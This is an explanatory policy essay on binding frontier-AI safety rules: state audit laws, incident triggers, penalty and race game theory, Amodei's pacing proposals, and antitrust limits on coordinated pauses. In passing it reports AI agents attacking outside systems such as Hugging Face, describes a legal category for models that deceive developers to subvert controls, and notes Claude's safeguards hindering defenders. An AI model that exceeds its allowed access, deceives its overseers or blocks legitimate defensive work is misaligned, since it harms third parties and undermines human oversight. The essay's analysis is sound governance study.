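California took a different approach to audits on September 9, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which does not require developers to undergo them. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria by January 1, 2028, for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

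According to a letter from BSA, a software industry association, amendments of August 24 removed a proposed AI standards commission and state-written minimum standards from SB 813, and made clear that developers need not hire an auditor. BSA welcomed the changes but still thought the scheme premature. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the Senate voted 31 to 7 for the bill in January and 39 to 0 for the amended version.

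A companion law regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry, due by January 1, 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of compliance with state AI law. The state can remove auditors who break the rules on independence, and anyone can report misconduct.

A developer in California that skips its audit pays no fine under SB 813. But if someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, an audit that met the state's standards is relevant evidence, though not conclusive, and a developer without one has less to show the court. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws are a first step towards requiring more audits. OpenAI said it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would do so, with federally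 licensed auditors.

### The parts of an enforceable text

Whichever route the parties choose, someone will have to prove a breach from the wording of the rule. The first step is to show that the event triggering the duty has occurred. Illinois has a good trigger for audits. The duty applies every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer. Anyone can check this from the date and the company's accounts.

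The trigger for reporting incidents is much harder to apply. Under the laws of California and Illinois, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. It might still count under a separate category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls. That category applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack began as a hacking exercise and spilled onto the internet, so lawyers could argue for months about whether it meets those conditions. A trigger such as "any unauthorised access by a model to a computer outside the test environment" would have settled the matter.

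Next, the duty has to be measurable. The accord's "as intended" standard does not meet this requirement, and the Illinois audit meets it only partly, because much of what the auditor checks is whether the company followed a framework it wrote itself. Not For Private Gain reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, and considers it weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input", so an auditor could not find the company in breach if it chose not to. A measurable duty would name the tests, the number of hours that outside specialists get to attack the safeguards, and the result that counts as a failure.

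Inspectors also need access. The Illinois act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. In return, the developer can require auditors to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions are sensible because a stolen copy of the model would itself be dangerous. The reporting rules are weaker. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and state officials receive the redacted copy too. If the most damaging finding is redacted, the attorney general may need a subpoena to learn of it.

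A neutral decider should be someone neither side can reward or dismiss. Judges and jointly chosen arbitrators usually meet that test. Auditors meet it less well, because the developer hires them. Illinois bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. Representative Ro Khanna has suggested that auditors report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, which would at least give the findings to someone who did not commission the audit.

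Penalties work better in steps. If a text provides only for an enormous fine, officials will rarely impose it for a report that arrives a week late, and companies will learn that they can report late without being punished. Illinois has some steps in place, with fines of $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, up to $1 million for a first serious violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A fuller set of steps for a skipped audit could start with a public notice and a 30-day deadline, go on to daily fines, and end with a ban on releasing new models until the auditor has reported. The right size for a fine depends on what the developer gains by breaking the rule, while a ban restricts a company however much money it has.

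### Keeping the rule up to date

An enforceable rule can still fail if it no longer covers the models that matter. SB 315 copies SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but computation is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and the relation between the two changes. If better methods divide the computation needed for a given ability by *g* each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. If *g* is 3, in two years a developer could build a model as dangerous as today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninth of the threshold, and the law would not apply. Cheaper chips would also bring more companies with unremarkable models over the threshold.

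The revenue threshold has a similar weakness. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could train a frontier model and avoid the duties that apply to large developers. California's legislators partly anticipated this, writing in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require additional legislation.

An updating clause lets the parties correct the number without renegotiating the whole agreement. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final act, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes in a yearly review, the first due by January 1, 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis. The changes take effect only if the legislature adopts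 them, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. SB 813's voluntary standard is easier to update than SB 53's compulsory one, because it lets an agency revise its criteria for auditors as technology develops.

An official who can change a law's threshold can decide which companies the law covers, so voters may want elected legislators to make that choice. But if the legislature is busy or divided, the old threshold stays in place, which benefits any developer that falls below it. A better clause would let the agency adjust the threshold within limits set by the legislature, after hearing from developers and civil society, and would specify what happens if the agency misses its review deadline. For instance, the threshold might automatically fall by half, which would give developers a reason to help finish the review on time.

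## Why would a developer accept binding rules?

A developer may want to be more careful than it can be while competing with less careful rivals. Safety testing takes time, during which a rival can release a better model and win over the customers and investors whose money would have funded the developer's next one. Thomas (2026) calls this a collective action problem in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Each company cuts back a little on safety because its rivals might, and all of them end up taking more risk than they would have chosen together. A rule that binds every developer would ease the fear of falling behind, but each would be tempted to break it while the others kept it.

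### A race between two developers

Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to hold back a new model until safety work catches up or race ahead. The illustrative numbers below show how good each result is for each company, counting both profit and the danger of an accident, with A's number first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

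If company B holds back, company A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for each company whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It explains how a company can refuse to slow down alone and still sincerely want a law that slows everyone. If the law takes 2 points from any company that races, A gets only 2 by racing when B holds back and −1 when B races, so A does better to hold back either way.

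The table assumes that a lead over the other company is worth more than a shared slowdown. A developer that feared losing control of its own models might value the lead at only 2. It would then hold back if it were sure that B would too, and inspectors who could assure it of that might matter more than fines. Outsiders can't easily tell the two kinds of developer apart, because both would say they will slow down if everyone else does.

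Competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Those companies then usually become more interested in those practices. But this probably works better for cheap safeguards than for a delay of several months.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

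In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on February 24 dropped that unconditional promise. In it, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

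Two conditional promises to delay replaced it. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, the situation where a promise to delay would hurt Anthropic most.

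The race was only one of Anthropic's reasons for giving up the promise. Anthropic (2026) also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and thought the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone. According to the policy, the feared situation, in which one developer pauses while others race on, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before finding out what it would lose by keeping it. Any developer can cite competition when it wants to drop a burdensome voluntary commitment, and outsiders have few ways to check whether that is the real reason.

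In June 2026 Anthropic said it would slow or pause AI development if other well-resourced developers in several countries did so under the same conditions, and if everyone could verify it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*. Anthropic does not have to give anything up under this offer until the others accept.

Developers have nevertheless slowed down on their own for short periods. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused some for several weeks after their models attacked outside systems in the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

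### How large a penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will keep a deal if breaking it doesn't pay. Let *p* be the chance that someone detects a breach and makes the company pay, *F* the penalty, and *G* the gain from the breach. The company keeps the deal when

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*.

Suppose a developer could gain $600 million by skipping a required test and releasing its model three months early, and inspectors have a 30% chance of catching it. To deter the developer, the penalty would have to be at least $600 million ÷ 0.3, or $2 billion.

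| Penalty | Expected cost at a 30% chance of detection | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $300,000 | Impossible, even at 100% |
| 3% of a $50 billion turnover ($1.5 billion) | $450 million | 40% |
| $2 billion | $600 million | 30% |

The state laws cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, one six-hundredth of the gain in this example. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models. Even the maximum fine would not deter the breach at a 30% chance of detection, but better inspection could raise that chance enough that it would. The regulator could also order the developer to withdraw the model and give up the $600 million. Together with the fine, the developer would then lose $2.1 billion, enough to deter the breach even at a 30% chance of detection.

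Real companies also worry about their reputation and about accidents, so a smaller fine might sometimes be enough. But Thomas argues that developers will discount the threat of lawsuits after a catastrophe because they could never pay for damage on that scale. The penalty therefore has to apply when a developer skips the test, before anyone is hurt.

### When rivals can punish each other

Developers compete again with each generation of models, so they can also punish a cheat by going back to racing. In the payoff table, a developer that keeps the deal gets 3 in every round. One that breaks it gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, because its rival stops holding back. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value the developer places on the next round relative to this one. Keeping the deal is at least as good when

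3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. A developer that values the next round even half as much as this one would keep the deal without any regulator, as long as its rival would notice a breach.

This works much less well if one breakthrough could settle the race, because a rival that has already lost can't punish the winner. If breaking the deal could bring a decisive lead worth 20 instead of 4, δ would have to be at least 17/19, or about 0.89. A patient developer with a δ of 0.9 would still keep the deal, but only barely. If there were also a 10% chance each round that the race would end for other reasons, its effective δ would fall to 0.81 and it would do better to cheat.

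Such a breakthrough has become easier to imagine. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In November Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. That would make a secret lead less valuable, because the developer could not immediately use it to get further ahead.

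*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates of the waiting period's effect by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the period applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer.

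### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps towards a slower race:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, partly because competition law may forbid it.
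3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic has already agreed to admit the evaluators, and Amodei presents them as the key to verifying any pacing commitment. In the penalty formula, they would raise *p*. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). For the third step, Amodei thought the most feasible option was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

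Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk replied, "Dario is right", and later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto also counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the plan's supporters but mentions no commitment from him.

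Musk's version would leave out much of the danger that Amodei describes. About 95% of the agents in the July attack ran on an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight, so withholding that model from the public did not prevent the attack. Recursive self-improvement also happens inside companies, before any release.

A developer can agree with a rule in principle and still resist the inspection needed to enforce it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting the evaluators in, but writes that neither has given them the full access it promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

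On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that he called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

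The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than its June offer, because it could cost the company money whatever rivals do. But the effect on safety may be small. Using its model, the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic could also afford to wait. It had raised $81 billion eleven days earlier in the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

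### What happens if the talks fail

A developer that doesn't trust its rivals may still accept a rule if it expects a worse one otherwise. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf described such negotiations as taking place in the "shadow of hierarchy", where the parties bargain freely but know that a government could impose its own solution. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert studied voluntary environmental agreements in the European plastics and paper industries and found that the threat of legislation helped persuade companies to regulate themselves.

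A developer has more reason to accept a deal when the law it would otherwise face is more likely and more expensive. For illustration, suppose a developer sees a one-in-four chance of a law that would cost it $400 million a year. It should accept a deal that costs up to $100 million a year. If it comes to see the chance as three in four, it should accept one that costs up to $300 million. Campaigners who never join the talks can therefore improve the result by making the law more likely. The same reasoning explains why a developer might praise regulation in general while lobbying against each bill.

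In the United States, state laws are the most credible threat. Developers would prefer one national standard, and Congress could give them one through pre-emption, a federal law that stops states from making their own rules on the same subject. Thomas thinks a trade is possible because opponents of state regulation can't get pre-emption through Congress without support from safety advocates, who can't get enforceable federal rules if the industry blocks every bill. Thomas proposes that Congress create an industry body whose safety rules bind every frontier developer, with a federal agency able to overrule it.

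By the end of November 2026 the two sides had not made that trade. A 2025 attempt to block state laws without replacing them with federal rules had failed, and Amodei had publicly opposed it. In the November essay, Amodei described pre-emption as still "hotly debated" and argued that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also argued that companies that follow the law should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Thezvi agrees, and would accept only narrow pre-emption of state rules on matters the federal law already covers.

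Amodei's version would protect careful developers from being undercut by careless ones, but it would not give the industry a single set of rules, so a company that wants pre-emption mainly to escape state laws would have little reason to support it. The federal threat is also weak, because according to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

Developers would have less reason to agree to strict federal rules if Congress had already blocked state laws. A safer bargain would suspend state laws only once the federal rules were in force, and restore them if the federal agency stopped enforcing the federal rules.

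### Would the rules protect the biggest companies?

Some critics think developers want binding rules to keep out competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies could not afford the testing and paperwork that established ones could. The leading developers spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and some are losing money. A joint slowdown would let them spend less without fear of falling behind a rival. In the payoff table, the 3 that each company gets from mutual restraint could come as much from that saving as from greater safety.

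The magazine compares the plan to American railway companies' lobbying for published rates. Publication exposed any company that secretly undercut the agreed price, which helped hold the cartel together. Embedded evaluators could do the same for a pacing agreement. This is a real difficulty, because verification makes any agreement easier to enforce, whether good or bad. Inspectors can show that companies are keeping their deal, but not whether it serves the public.

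The magazine also worries that rules could harm open models, which anyone can download and run. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, Claude's safeguards against questions about hacking hindered the work, so the company used an open model called GLM. Rules that drove out such models could leave defenders dependent on a few companies.

Thomas replies that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of compliance would hardly keep anyone out. A public comment process would let new companies object to unfair rules, and a government agency could reject them. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A speed limit would restrict the leading companies first and give the others time to catch up, so a leader that cared only about its position would have little reason to want one. But these replies are weaker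 for a rule that restricts open models, or for a licence that only existing companies can realistically obtain. Whether a rule favours existing companies depends largely on who writes its thresholds and whether outsiders can challenge them.

### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

A rule that binds every American developer still leaves out the Chinese ones, so the whole United States could be the player in the payoff table that holds back and gets 0. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically", according to Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO*. An agreement with China would solve this, but the think tank CFR describes what Anthropic wants as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's September proposal an attempt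 to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto.

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he estimates that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, which leaves some room to slow down. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He also wants to protect the American lead with tighter controls on chip exports and better defences against the theft of models, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

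Slowing American AI development might also slow China's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or distil (train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers). Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and slows its progress by six months. If Chinese developers aren't slowed at all, the lead shrinks to three months. If having less to copy slows them by three months, the lead shrinks only to six. The argument is weaker for advances that Chinese developers make independently.

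Lifland thinks this room is far too small, because making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead. An international agreement is therefore probably necessary, in Lifland's view. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and the two disagree largely about how long the safety work will take.

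A domestic rule could also adjust to what China does. The AI Futures Project suggests setting a maximum level of risk for American developers, tightening it if China adopts similar rules and relaxing it if China speeds up. American developers would then have less reason to fear that a binding rule would hold them back while China raced on. But if China did race, the rule would allow more danger just as the danger was growing.

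## Can competing developers lawfully agree on safety limits?

An agreement among developers to slow down may break American competition law, even if they all sign it to prevent a disaster. Developers can probably exchange reports of dangerous model behaviour with little legal risk. A joint promise to delay their next models is much riskier because it resembles the agreements that courts treat most harshly.

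### Why a joint slowdown looks like a limit on output

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, those words would cover most business contracts, so the Supreme Court reads them as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. But some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers, rig bids or limit output, are illegal per se, or in themselves. In these cases the plaintiff has to prove only that the competitors made the agreement, and the court does not consider why they made it.

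If four developers agree that none of them will release a more capable model before July, their customers get better models later than they would under competition, much as drivers get less petrol if oil companies agree to pump less. Holland & Knight expects a court to view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research very differently if each developer sets its own timetable.

Courts sometimes weigh the effects of an agreement to limit output instead of condemning it automatically. The Supreme Court did this with a limit on televised college football in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), because a sports league cannot exist unless rival teams agree on some rules. It still struck the limit down. Developers would find it hard to use the same argument, since they already sell models without a pacing agreement.

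### Safety as a defence

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work that endangered the public. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry could not opt out by arguing that competition was dangerous.

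Developers who say that racing makes them cut corners on testing make much the same argument. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, therefore doubts that a pause would be lawful under the rule of reason, because a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. The cases differ, though, in that the engineers' ban covered simple projects as well as dangerous ones, while a pause could be limited to models that had failed a test. Felstead also points out that an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the developers, and thinks a court might be more lenient for that reason.

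Developers would do better to argue that an agreement helps competition. A common safety test, for example, would let customers compare models. But this argument would justify sharing the test, not an agreement to delay releases.

### Three versions of a coordinated pause

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which dangerous test results, not a fixed date, would trigger a pause:

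1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. The other developers are notified and pause work on similar models.
4. Developers investigate the dangerous capability and reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the scheme defines in advance.

Felstead analyses several versions of the scheme and finds that the legal risk rises with the level of commitment.

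| Version | How a pause starts | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate voluntary pauses | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each developer has its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate |
| Formal agreement | Developers promise one another to pause | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |

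The shared auditor is clever because the developers never sign a contract with each other. But suppose developer A's model fails a test and the auditor tells developer B to stop work too. B's model has not failed, and B probably accepted this term only because it expected its rivals to accept it as well. A court could conclude that the separate contracts add up to one agreement.

Recent cases about hotel software show how uncertain this is. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a federal appeals court in July revived a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through shared pricing software. The hotels allegedly knew that their competitors were also giving the software private data. In 2025, another appeals court, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels.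 An auditor that handles safety tests differs from software that recommends prices, but a developer's lawyer could not promise that a judge would agree.

Felstead mainly argues that the features that make a pause credible are also evidence of an agreement. A developer will stop only if it trusts its rivals to stop, so it wants firm commitments, notice of failed tests, inspections, and consequences for cheating. Each of these would help a plaintiff prove who agreed to what. Developers could leave the terms vague to reduce the legal risk, but then they would have less reason to trust one another.

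OpenAI's charter vaguely promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project if that project comes close to building AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) discusses this clause. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and that consent could create an illegal agreement.

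### The first lawsuit

The first lawsuit came before developers had signed any pacing agreement. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies reached an agreement to slow down, mostly on September 12, when Amodei published the pacing proposal and the heads of the other three endorsed it. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

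The plaintiffs accept that AI could be dangerous. They do not object to each company deciding on its own to slow down, Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

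The case has two apparent weaknesses. First, praising a rival's essay is not a promise to do what it proposes, and Musk said that research was unlikely to slow. Second, the subscribers may struggle to show that they lost anything. Legal 500 describes a recent case in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers would similarly have to show that they would have had better models without the alleged agreement.

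But the suit was still pending in mid-November, when a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Successful private plaintiffs in antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. Suppose that 10 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less. Each subscriber would have lost $12 a year, or $120 million in total, and the companies would owe $360 million for each year of the slowdown.

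Larger liability could undo the gains from cooperation. In the earlier example, two developers each get 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If a lawsuit over their agreement to hold back takes 2 points from each, they end up with 1 each, no better off than if they had raced.

### Guidance and research ventures

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could reduce the risk by explaining what they consider legal. Their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, described "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to harm competition, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies are now updating the guidelines. Felstead wants the agencies to state in the new version when a court should judge a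 pause by the rule of reason.

A developer with a specific plan can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how the department would apply antitrust law to the plan. On September 17, 2026, Stanley Woodward, who leads the department's antitrust work, said any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but none had asked for one. Woodward was also considering updating the government's 2014 guidance on cybersecurity, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

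The 2014 guidance covers technical information about threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes it as a useful template for sharing information about weaknesses in AI models, but not necessarily for agreements about release dates or the pace of development. Guidance cannot stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing, though a judge may find it persuasive.

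The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives somewhat stronger protection because it binds the courts. Judges must apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and the act can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. It could cover joint safety tests and exchanges of research results. However, it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it probably would not protect a pause. Felstead suggests amending the act to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and undergo a transparent review.

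In a 2025 joint evaluation, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only publicly released ones. Felstead thinks they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. If so, that is an important limit, because the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face mostly involved an unreleased model.

### Asking the government together

Rivals may lobby the government together, even for rules that would hurt other companies. The Supreme Court established this protection in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), after railway companies jointly campaigned for laws against their trucking competitors. Developers can therefore ask Congress together for a mandatory pause without breaking antitrust law.

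Competing developers cannot lawfully pause work together to put pressure on Congress. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court found the boycott illegal per se, although its purpose was to change the law. Lobbying a private standards body is riskier under antitrust law than lobbying a legislature. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring helped pack a meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep plastic pipes out of its code. The Court denied the company the antitrust protection given to those who lobby government, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law.

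### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had already proposed a similar measure, which would let developers share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But an exemption for sharing information would not allow developers to agree on a slowdown.

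By October, some AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

Ferguson said, describing this as his personal opinion, that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because they are asking for barriers that would protect them from challengers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, who objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The FTC has since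 begun investigating several AI companies, but for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They want to structure safety talks differently until Washington has better leadership. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, agrees that companies need no exemption, because the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. For such cooperation, Mondaq advises companies to define the project narrowly, exchange as little commercially sensitive information as possible, keep making their own decisions, and check that they are not shutting out competitors.

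These critics have a strong case when developers only want to share warnings or test each other's models. A joint slowdown is different because the companies would no longer decide for themselves when to release a model. Mondaq also warns that private plaintiffs may sue over safety measures that regulators accept. Kanter claims more broadly that AI companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products. If that is true, there is little reason to risk an exemption. But if being careful alone puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage, as Anthropic argues, talks that leave every decision to the individual company will not solve the problem.

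Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One said industries had long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another also opposed an exemption but thought the major developers' incentives had already proved inadequate, and wanted the government to regulate AI directly.

An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". It exempts agreements that bring progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. The EU generally favours joint research, as shown by a 2023 regulation quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*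 (Felstead, 2025). In 1999 the European Commission let makers of washing machines agree to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. An AI pause would have a public benefit, like the washing machine agreement, but would hold back technology, like the carmakers' agreement.

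### A legal duty to pause

Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop when a model crossed a specified danger threshold, a developer that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. The statute could also include the notifications, inspections and penalties that would be incriminating in a private agreement.

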